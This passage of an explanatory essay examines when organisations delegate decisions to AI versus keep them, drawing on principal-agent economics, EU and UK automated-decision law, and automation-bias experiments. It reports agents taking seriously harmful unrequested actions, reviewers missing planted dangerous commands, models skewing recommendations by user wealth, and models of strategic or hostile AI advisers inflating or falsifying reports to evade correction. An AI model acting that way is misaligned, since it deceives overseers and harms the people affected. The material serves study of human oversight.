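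The agreement rate does not distinguish these reviewers. Two of them agree nine times in ten, but one earns the bank 0.25 and the other 0.19. Another two agree every time, but only one of them would notice the letter about the lost job. A manager who required a minimum number of overrides would push the officer with the unbiased system to reverse correct decisions. The right to overrule does not distinguish the reviewers either, because all five have it.

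*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) requires more than a bare right to override. It counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. The officer who cannot check any file rightly fails this standard. But the standard covers only what a reviewer is able to do, so someone with full access to the evidence who never opens a file would meet it and still fail the test of responsiveness.

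### Deference and inattention

An officer who cannot check a system and an officer who isn't paying attention may both follow every recommendation, but they differ in what would make them stop. In the version of the example where a default costs 3, suppose the vendor retrains the system and its bias rises from 0.5 to 3. An officer who deferred for a reason, such as the system's repayment record or an auditor's report, will stop following it once she learns of the change. If she then refuses everyone, the bank breaks even. An inattentive officer keeps approving loans and loses 0.08 per application.

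Rational deference can therefore pass a second version of the test, in which the case stays the same and the overseer's knowledge of the system changes. A loan officer who defers in this way uses her own judgement to choose her adviser, as does a patient who follows a good doctor's advice, but she still delegates the individual loan decisions. She makes the same loans the system would have made and cannot catch an error in any of them.

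The distinction matters most to an organisation that wants to restore control. More time or a better incentive may help a reviewer who could check the files but doesn't, but it won't help one who has no independent information. Telling the second reviewer to be more sceptical may make her decisions worse. She needs information of her own to compare with the recommendation. A principal who has such information can do better by listening to the advice and then deciding than by delegating the decision, so the two are no longer equivalent.

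### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have also had to draw this line, because they regulate decisions made by machines more strictly than decisions people make with a machine's help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let organisations easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign the decision.

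The EU Court of Justice rejected one version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

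The Court ruled that calculating the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. It was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had formally decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

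In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court based its finding on the score's real influence rather than the bank's formal authority. But the evidence for that influence was close to an agreement rate, meaning how often the bank's decisions matched the score, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took it from the German court's description. A bank whose staff examined every low-scoring applicant and found good grounds to refuse nearly all of them would produce the same figures. The finding also covered only refusals, and a bank that automatically refuses low scorers but studies everyone else's files has delegated only those refusals.

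Article 22 still restricts automated decisions in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links it to an €825 million fine for Uber. The European Commission proposed changing the article in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. By March 2026, a compromise draft in the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

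As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A credit officer could have all these abilities and still approve every loan without reading the application. For remote biometric identification, the article also generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

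These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives 2 August 2028 for systems that manufacturers build into products.

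Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Britain restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. Unless sensitive data are involved, an organisation may generally take them if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

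The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, none of the five reviewers in the table would leave a decision entirely automated, including the one who reverses recommendations at random.

The general British test is stricter, at least as the ICO, the national data protection regulator, interprets it. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March, a human reviewer should:

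- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests

The reviewer should do this for every decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should keep a record of how she was involved. By these criteria, the officer who cannot check any file is not meaningfully involved, because she cannot consider the data. Nor is the officer who reverses recommendations at random, because she has the authority but ignores the evidence. The officer who reads only the large files is meaningfully involved only in those decisions. The draft explicitly rules out ad hoc spot checks, and the regulator's guidance on recruitment, *Meaningful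 human involvement*, adds that employers must review every candidate, not just the high scorers.

The draft comes close to the test of responsiveness, but whether one of its examples passes that test depends on facts that an outsider cannot see. In the example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but it would fail the responsiveness test if the manager would have issued the same warning after learning that the trains had been on strike.

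The ICO has worried about empty reviews for some time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation. The ICO's new guidance on automated decisions is not final. *AdTech 3.0*, a report the regulator published on 13 November 2026, still listed it as forthcoming. The finished version will inform a statutory code of practice.

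Many organisations may be delegating decisions to their tools without realising it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools to the ICO as decision support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement.

The law can also prohibit an arrangement that makes economic sense, because the law protects applicants, whose interests are not included in the model. The bank in the first example loses only 0.01 per application by following a system it cannot check, and hiring people to read the files might cost more. But one in five of the applicants it turns down would have repaid, and no one at the bank has considered their cases.

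## What people catch when they review AI actions and advice

To test whether a reviewer really decides, an auditor can change one relevant fact and see whether her decision changes. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has funded a similar test of people who approve a coding tool's actions.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks her to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

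A 97 per cent approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98 per cent. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant a request they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that it was about to make the default. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through,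 and the other 110 got past both.

At the testers' average rate, reviewers facing 20 dangerous requests in 1,000 would stop about three and approve the other 17. After 50 prompts, they would stop only one of the 20. If they refused 3 per cent of all requests, as Claude Code's users do, about 27 of the 30 requests they refused would be safe. Refusing 30 requests at random would stop fewer than one dangerous request on average, so these reviewers respond to the content of requests, but only weakly. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two groups of people.

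The testers were in a test environment, not working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than a developer who could lose a month of her own work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the hastiest from the start. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check, and it does not list the commands it planted.

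Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and a model graded the harm, so something other than the form of review may explain the difference.

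Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, nearly half of the tool's command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The remaining prompts should therefore include fewer routine requests, but users still approve almost all of them.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than single steps

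Anthropic does not explain why users reject plans 13 times as often as single requests. One likely reason is that a user can compare a plan with what she wanted, which she already knows. If she asked for a new button and the plan is to rewrite the login page, she can see the problem without any technical checking. But to tell whether a command that deletes a folder is dangerous, she may have to look at what the folder contains.

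She also has more to gain from reading the plan. There is usually one plan per task, whereas Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Correcting a plan changes everything that follows from it, while refusing one command may only delay the work. She loses little by refusing a plan, because Claude can offer another.

The 39 per cent figure may also overstate how well people review plans. Some rejections will be changes of mind or matters of taste, and Anthropic did not plant harmful steps in plans to test whether users would notice. A plan can leave out the dangerous detail. A user who approves "remove the old test data" has not seen the command that does it, which may delete the wrong folder.

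### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias, or excessive reliance on automated systems, in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention and said people are most likely to fail to check independently under a heavy mental load. Recent experiments with language models measure how often people accept incorrect advice, and some also measure how often they reject correct advice.

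*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and sources. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Way of answering | Correct answers |
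|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 82.6% |
| Following the AI every time | 87.5% |
| Choosing the right answer whenever either had it | 94.0% |

The advice helped the doctors considerably, but they would have scored even higher by delegating every answer to the system. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Many of their remaining errors came from keeping their own answer when the AI was right.

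When the AI was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Many doctors read a source as support for a false answer, even though a citation ought to turn soft information into hard information. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, though. The doctors judged the support themselves, and those already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

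The doctors also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it.

Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the tempting one at random. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to an adviser that was wrong half the time therefore raised overall accuracy by about 5 points, to about 51 per cent, and raised people's confidence in their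 answers by about 12 points.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The table uses their first conversations, on questions they had answered confidently, when the model disagreed with them.

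| Experiment | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, doctors | 35% | 36% |
| Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot | 80% | 7% |
| Jones and colleagues, students | 57% | 16% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Shaw and Nave's figures cover everyone who consulted the chatbot, including people who would have reached the same answer alone, while the other two experiments count only disagreements. In all three, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they were not simply accepting everything. But only the doctors resisted wrong advice more often than they accepted it.

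Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In their third experiment, with 420 students, the model was either right every time or wrong every time for four rounds. Some students learned the correct answer after each round and others did not. In the last round, the model argued against the answer each student had been most confident about, which was always correct.

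| Model's earlier record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. Few overseers get the quick feedback that helped here. For example, an official who signs a budget of 0.7 may never learn whether 0.6 would have been enough. In an earlier experiment with feedback, students noticed that a model was often wrong but could not tell error from bias. They thought the model was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

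The model persuaded 42 per cent of students when it could discuss the question, but only 17 per cent when it just stated its answer. An official may therefore be more likely to sign a budget recommendation that comes with reasons, even if she cannot check any of them. However, the model in this study was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, and an ordinary assistant may be easier to resist.

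A biased adviser is harder to catch than one that makes obvious mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five applicants for interview, across 16 occupations. The researchers used work histories of similar quality and signalled race through names and club memberships. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and other candidates at equal rates. When simulated recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes swayed.

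The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without passing over a better one. Case-by-case review is a weak defence against bias in this situation because each recommendation is defensible on its own. The moderate bias in particular would become clear only to someone who looked at many recommendations together. The experiment does not show how many participants would have followed the AI if that had meant rejecting a better candidate.

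### A reviewer with her own information and her own bias

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment knew things that the AI did not. In 48 of the 92 cases where it was wrong, they had started with the right answer. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks when an organisation should give the final say to a reviewer who has private information but is also biased. In this model, the organisation is the principal and the reviewer is the agent. The AI has no aims of its own and supplies a prediction that both can see.

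Xu's example comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest scores automatically lead to further action, and a social worker decides the other cases. Suppose the county wants to investigate whenever the chance that a child is in danger exceeds 30 per cent, but the social worker finds investigations burdensome and would open one only above 50 per cent. The two disagree about every case in between, a range Xu calls the disagreement interval.

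Suppose also that the county assigns a loss of 7 to missing a child in danger and a loss of 3 to a needless investigation, which is why its cut-off is 30 per cent. In one group of cases, the algorithm puts the chance of danger at 70 per cent. If the county investigates all of them, its average loss is 0.90. It could instead let the social worker decide after she calls the family's doctor. The table shows what happens if the call gives the right answer 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

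| Reliability of the call | Danger after a reassuring call | Social worker's response | County's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | Investigates anyway | 0.90 |
| 75% | 44% | Drops the case; the county would investigate | 1.45 |
| 90% | 21% | Drops the case; the county would too | 0.58 |

If the call is unreliable, the social worker never changes the decision, so giving her the final say achieves nothing. If it is reliable, she closes the cases that the county would also want closed. If its reliability is in between, it can persuade her to close a case that the county would keep open given the same information. Xu proves that, in general, the final say helps only if the reviewer's information can lead her to either decision and the organisation would make the same decision each time if it had that information.

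Better information can therefore make a biased reviewer more harmful, as it does between the first two rows. An organisation free to choose can avoid the damage by deciding such cases itself. A rule that a human must decide every case removes that choice, and in the middle row it leaves the county worse off than having no human would. Xu treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as such a rule, which is a strong reading because the article does not generally require a person to decide each case.

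More accurate predictions can also make the outcome worse, because they can lead a reluctant reviewer to do nothing. Suppose the social worker's call is right 75 per cent of the time and the probability of danger in a typical case is 30 per cent. With no algorithm, she investigates after a worrying call, and the county's average loss is 1.05. An algorithm then sorts the cases into two equal groups, with probabilities of 20 and 40 per cent. In the first group, even a worrying call raises the probability of danger only to 43 per cent, so she never investigates. The average loss across both groups rises to about 1.28, and the county cannot reduce it by deciding either group itself.

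Xu assumes that the organisation knows the reviewer's bias and that she correctly combines the prediction with her own information. The second assumption fails for the doctors who abandoned correct answers after misreading a citation. The model also does not cover an AI with its own bias, which the reviewer's bias might offset or reinforce. It does suggest asking, before adding a human reviewer, which decisions she could change and whether the organisation would want her to change them.

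### Attention and ability

Anthropic's testers may have missed the dangerous command because they did not read it or because they did not recognise the danger. If the fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent is a real effect of longer sessions, inattention probably caused it, since people are unlikely to forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like. Either cause could explain why the rate was only 17 per cent at the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers would have recognised the command if asked directly.

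Paying people to be accurate only partly offset the effect of wrong AI advice in one experiment, which suggests that inattention is not the whole problem. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 843 people about visual details in films, using questions that the AI got wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among people who could consult the AI, these payments raised correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent and "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 per cent. People with no AI and no payments answered 28 per cent correctly and said "I don't know" 32 per cent of the time. The stakes were small, but participants who could not remember a film had no way to check the AI's answer, however much they cared about being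 right.

How much people check can also depend on how well they can spot errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides rationally how much AI output to check. Suppose a user needs 30 seconds to read a command properly, 2 per cent of commands are dangerous, and each dangerous one she approves would take her an hour to repair. If she would recognise 45 per cent of the dangerous commands, reading saves her an average of 32 seconds of repair time per command, so it is just worth doing. If she would recognise only 40 per cent, it saves her 29 seconds, and she does better to approve everything unread.

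Huang and colleagues find such abrupt switches under general conditions. Two workers with almost the same skill can behave very differently, and the one who stops checking need not be lazy or biased. Her employer may still want her to read the commands, because the company could lose far more than an hour if a database is deleted. Making the dangerous commands easier to recognise would change her calculation, but reminding her to concentrate would not.

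Experiments with planted errors may also misrepresent how well people catch AI errors, because the researcher decides where the errors fall. An AI's own errors may fall on cases that people also find hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. The pathologist had been right without the AI in only 12 of the 93. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so rejecting its answer in favour of their own would not have helped.

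## AI advisers whose aims are uncertain

In the standard example, delegation beats advice because a strategic adviser with a known bias reports only an interval. The argument assumes that the principal knows the bias and that the adviser chooses its words with her reaction in mind. Both assumptions may fail for an AI system, because its users rarely know its bias and it may state a figure without considering how they will discount it. Researchers can at least test for strategic wording by giving a model a bias and reading what it writes.

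### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as advisers in the uniform-quadratic example. Each prompt gave the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias and its own goal, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, some told it that honesty was important, and some did neither. Including later extensions, the team logged 39,569 calls.

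A program played the official. It had learned from each model's other messages how that model's wording related to the true state, and used this to estimate the state behind each new message. The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale where 0 means nothing and 1 means the official learns which of 20 equal bands contains the state. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its calls.

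| Bias | Revealed by the models | Revealed in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The models stated the true state plus their bias instead of giving an interval, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would typically write 0.72 when the state was 0.6. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. Whether 0.72 is a lie depends on whether one reads it as a report of the state, which would be false, or as a statement of the budget the model was told to aim for, which would be accurate.

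Some of the models could also produce the equilibrium intervals. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. These four models reason before they answer. The other four do not, and they almost never stated a correct interval.

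The formula for the intervals is standard, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data. To check this, the team asked for two more intervals than can exist. Despite the instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a true interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes calculated the answer. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. The team's original software missed the models' success with the hint because it read a message such as "Interval 7" as the number 7, so the percentages here come from a direct search of the message text.

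A model that knew the equilibrium intervals had no reason to use them in this experiment. The program playing the official could undo a constant exaggeration, so a model that added 0.12 lost about 0.0144 on average, whereas one that reported the intervals would have lost 0.0496. Adding the bias would have worked even better against an official who signs whatever number she reads, because she would sign exactly the budget the model wanted. The results therefore don't show that the models are honest. We would expect the same results from a candid adviser and from a selfish one that thinks its reader is naive. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the next experiment should test models in a setting where being vague benefits them.

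A deployed system also differs from these models because nobody writes its bias into the prompt. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as personal agents that recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The agents could read a profile of the user or the user's emails. Eight recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to poorer users who made the same request, although nobody had told them to. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

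A wealthier traveller may want a better seat, so the gap is not always a bias against her. But some models took her wealth into account even when she had asked for the cheapest flight, which is clearly a bias. She would have trouble noticing, because she sees only her own recommendations. The gap is also hard to remove by hiding data. When Priyanshu and colleagues withheld users' financial details, the gap for flights almost disappeared, but withholding only their employment details widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

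### Subtracting the bias

If the system always reports the state plus b, an official who knows b can subtract it and lose nothing. The models in the benchmark came close to this. At b = 0.12, their median loss was 0.0163, which is b² plus about 0.002, and the official would lose roughly that 0.002 after subtracting b. She would lose 0.0144 by delegating and 0.0121 with the best spending cap. With this kind of adviser, Dessein's ranking is reversed and she should keep the decision.

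Now suppose she doesn't know b but has a fair idea of its average. She subtracts the average from every recommendation, and each budget then misses by the difference between the actual bias and the average one. This gives:

- expected loss under corrected advice = variance of b
- expected loss under delegation = variance of b + (average of b)²

If b is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0025. The principal loses 0.0025 if she keeps the decision and uses corrected advice, and 0.0125 if she delegates. Uncertainty about b adds 0.0025 to both losses, so it doesn't weaken the case for keeping the decision, though it leaves her worse off when she does.

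Her estimate of the average can be rough. If she subtracts some other figure d, the second term becomes the square of the gap between d and the true average, so she still does better than delegating as long as d is between zero and twice the average. An official who thinks the average is 0.03 when it is really 0.1 gains by subtracting 0.03, but she would do worse than delegating if she got the direction wrong and added 0.03. Unlike the program in the benchmark, she can't compare the recommendations with a list of true states unless she works out some cases herself.

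When the bias differs greatly from case to case, correcting for the average achieves little. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiments, the flights recommended to wealthier users cost on average $85 more than those recommended when an agent knew nothing about the user, and the flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. Suppose all these users wanted the flights that an uninformed agent would pick. The average bias would be $17, and subtracting it from every recommendation would leave both groups $68 away from what they wanted. The correction would remove only 6 per cent of the squared loss.

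### An adviser that comes to expect the correction

Subtracting a bias of b from an AI system's figures works only while the system keeps adding exactly b. A strategic adviser who expects the subtraction inflates his figures to offset it, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, considers an adviser with many readers, some of whom see through the exaggeration while the rest follow his advice to the letter. He cannot tell them apart. If a share p of the readers remove the exaggeration completely, he reports:

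- message = state + b/(1 − p)

The adviser wants the average action to be b above the state. Only readers who take his report literally respond to his exaggeration, so he has to exaggerate more when there are fewer of them. With b = 0.1 and half the readers correcting for exaggeration, he adds 0.2. An official who has not noticed the change and still subtracts 0.1 ends up 0.1 too high, the same as if she had delegated. If nine readers in ten correct, he adds 1.0. Once nobody reads him literally, nothing limits the exaggeration, and he can again convey only which interval the state is in.

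Ottaviani had investors and financial advisers in mind. In his model, teaching more investors to discount advice harms those who still take it literally. When the adviser's bias b is 0.1 and all investors take the advice literally, each loses 0.01. If half of them learn to correct for the bias, that half loses nothing, but the others lose 0.04 each, so the average loss doubles. The calculation allows actions above 1, and Ottaviani suspects that the harm may not occur on a scale with an upper limit. An AI model that serves millions of people is in a similar position to this adviser if its training responds to what they do.

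A model with fixed weights does not change its advice when one official subtracts 0.1, but its advice could change later if its developer trained it on the outcomes. For instance, if training rewarded a budget system for larger final budgets, her correction would reduce the reward for writing 0.7, and training would push the system toward 0.8 without anyone intending it.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses an adviser that learns in this way. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. It usually sends the message with the highest estimated payoff and occasionally tries one at random. The decision-maker knows how the algorithm currently chooses messages and always responds with her best estimate of the state.

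When the algorithm wants higher actions than the principal does, the meanings of its messages never become fixed. In simulations, it typically sends the same message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it almost reveals the state, but it keeps switching to the message that used to mean the next state up, and switches again once she adjusts. Both parties still do better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game, so constant inflation need not destroy information if the principal keeps pace with it. Keeping pace is demanding, since an official who reviewed her discount only once a year would subtract the wrong amount for much of that year.

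The algorithm can learn to exaggerate even when its aims match the principal's exactly. Because some of its messages are random experiments, she treats all of them with caution and chooses actions closer to the middle of the scale. The algorithm then exaggerates to offset her caution. Calvano and colleagues chose a very simple learning method so that they could analyse it, and large language models may behave differently.

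### A bias that could point either way

An official may not know whether a new budget system favours spending or saving. Its developer might have trained it on departments' padded budgets or on a finance ministry's decisions to cut them. Ottaviani shows that not knowing the adviser's bias can help the official, even when the adviser is fully strategic.

Suppose the system's bias is either +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability. A recommendation of 0.6 could come from a state of 0.5 and an upward bias, or from a state of 0.7 and a downward one. The average of the two states is 0.6, so the official signs a budget of 0.6. The system has nothing to gain by exaggerating, because she signs its ideal budget.

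Near the ends of the scale, the reports bunch together. A system with an upward bias recommends 0.9 for every state from 0.8 to 1, and these states average 0.9, so she still has no reason to adjust the figure. A system with a downward bias does the same at 0.1. The outcome is the same as if she had delegated the decision with a floor of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9:

- expected loss under advice = b² − 4b³/3
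With b = 0.1, this is 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation. If she knew that the bias was +0.1, and the system knew that she knew, her loss under advice would be 0.0308. Learning the direction of a strategic adviser's bias therefore more than triples her loss if she keeps the decision. With a system that simply states its preferred figure, as the models in the benchmark did, the same discovery would reduce her loss to zero. Before she tries to measure a system's bias, it would help her to know whether the system adapts to what she learns.

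Ottaviani's result depends on upward and downward biases being equally likely. If an upward bias had a probability of 60 per cent, a recommendation of 0.6 would imply an average state of 0.58. She would sign less than 0.6, and the system would start inflating its figures. Ottaviani cites work by Morgan and Stocken on an adviser who is either unbiased or biased upward, where full honesty is again impossible. He expects delegation to remain the better choice when the bias is small and probably positive. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) also extends Crawford and Sobel's model to an uncertain bias and finds, in contrast to Dessein, that the decision-maker can prefer communication to delegation.

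### A friend or an enemy

In all these models, the adviser's aims differ modestly from the principal's. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI whose aims are either identical or opposite to the principal's, and the principal can't tell which. Her two protections are that she knows some totals the AI's report must match and that she decides what information the AI receives.

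Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and knows from past data that 40 of them need a risky treatment, but not which 40. It scores 1 point for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and scores 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Without further information it should treat nobody, since treating everyone would score −20.

The hospital now lets the AI see one more attribute, perhaps a pattern in heart recordings, and 40 of the patients have it. The AI knows how the pattern relates to the need for treatment, but the hospital does not. The hospital asks the AI what share of each group needs treatment, and treats any group for which the AI reports at least half.

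In the best case, the patients with the pattern are exactly the ones who need treatment, and a friendly AI reports this. The hospital treats them and scores 40. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but a hostile AI reports that none of the 40 patients with the pattern need it and that 40 of the other 60 do, which matches the known total. The hospital treats the 60, none of whom need it, and scores −60.

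Fudenberg and Liang call this pair of outcomes the trust point. At the distrust point, the AI gets no extra information, and the hospital scores 0 whatever the AI is like. A hedge point lies between them, where the hospital gives the AI an attribute that fewer patients have (19 in the table). The last column adds a case that Fudenberg and Liang do not study, in which the AI itself chooses which groups to treat.

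| Patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case if the AI recommends | Worst case if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (trust) | 40 | −60 | −60 |
| 19 (hedge) | 19 | −19 | −39 |
| None (distrust) | 0 | 0 | −20 |

A smaller marked group helps because the hospital knows that only 40 patients need treatment. To get the 81 patients outside a marked group of 19 treated, a hostile AI would have to report that at least 41 of them need it, which the hospital would know is false. At worst, the AI can have the 19 treated needlessly. If the marked group has 20 or more patients, the remainder is small enough for the false report to work, and the worst case becomes much worse.

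The hospital has no better way to protect itself. Because it doesn't know how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, it cannot check whether the AI is using the attribute properly. It can only limit how many patients the AI's answer affects, which means a friendly AI can help only those patients. If the hospital weighs the two extreme cases by the probability that the AI is hostile, it should choose trust when that probability is below about a third, the hedge when it is between a third and a half, and distrust when it is above a half.

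The right size for the group depends on how common the need is. If only 30 of the 100 patients needed treatment, the hospital could mark up to 30 with no risk that the AI would redirect treatment to the rest, because that would require at least 35 of the other 70 to need it. If 48 patients needed treatment, the hospital could safely mark only three. Known totals constrain a hostile AI least when treating and not treating look almost equally good, which is also when the hospital has most to gain from good advice.

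Because the AI only recommends, the hospital acts on a report only if the report would justify treatment. The last column of the table shows how much this protects the hospital. With 19 marked patients, an AI that decided for itself could treat the other 81, of whom 60 might not need treatment, and the worst case would fall from −19 to −39. The right to decide protects the hospital only if it also limits the AI's influence. At the trust point it gives no such protection, since a hostile AI does as much damage by recommending as by deciding.

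The method needs a large group of similar cases with a reliable total. The budget official makes a single decision and has no such total to check a recommendation of 0.7 against. The method also requires control over what the AI sees, which an organisation gives up when it lets a system read whole archives. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems and repeated interactions to later work. Most of the biases described so far involve partial alignment, and a designer who prepared only for an adversarial AI would lose much useful advice.

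### Weighing aims against accuracy and reach

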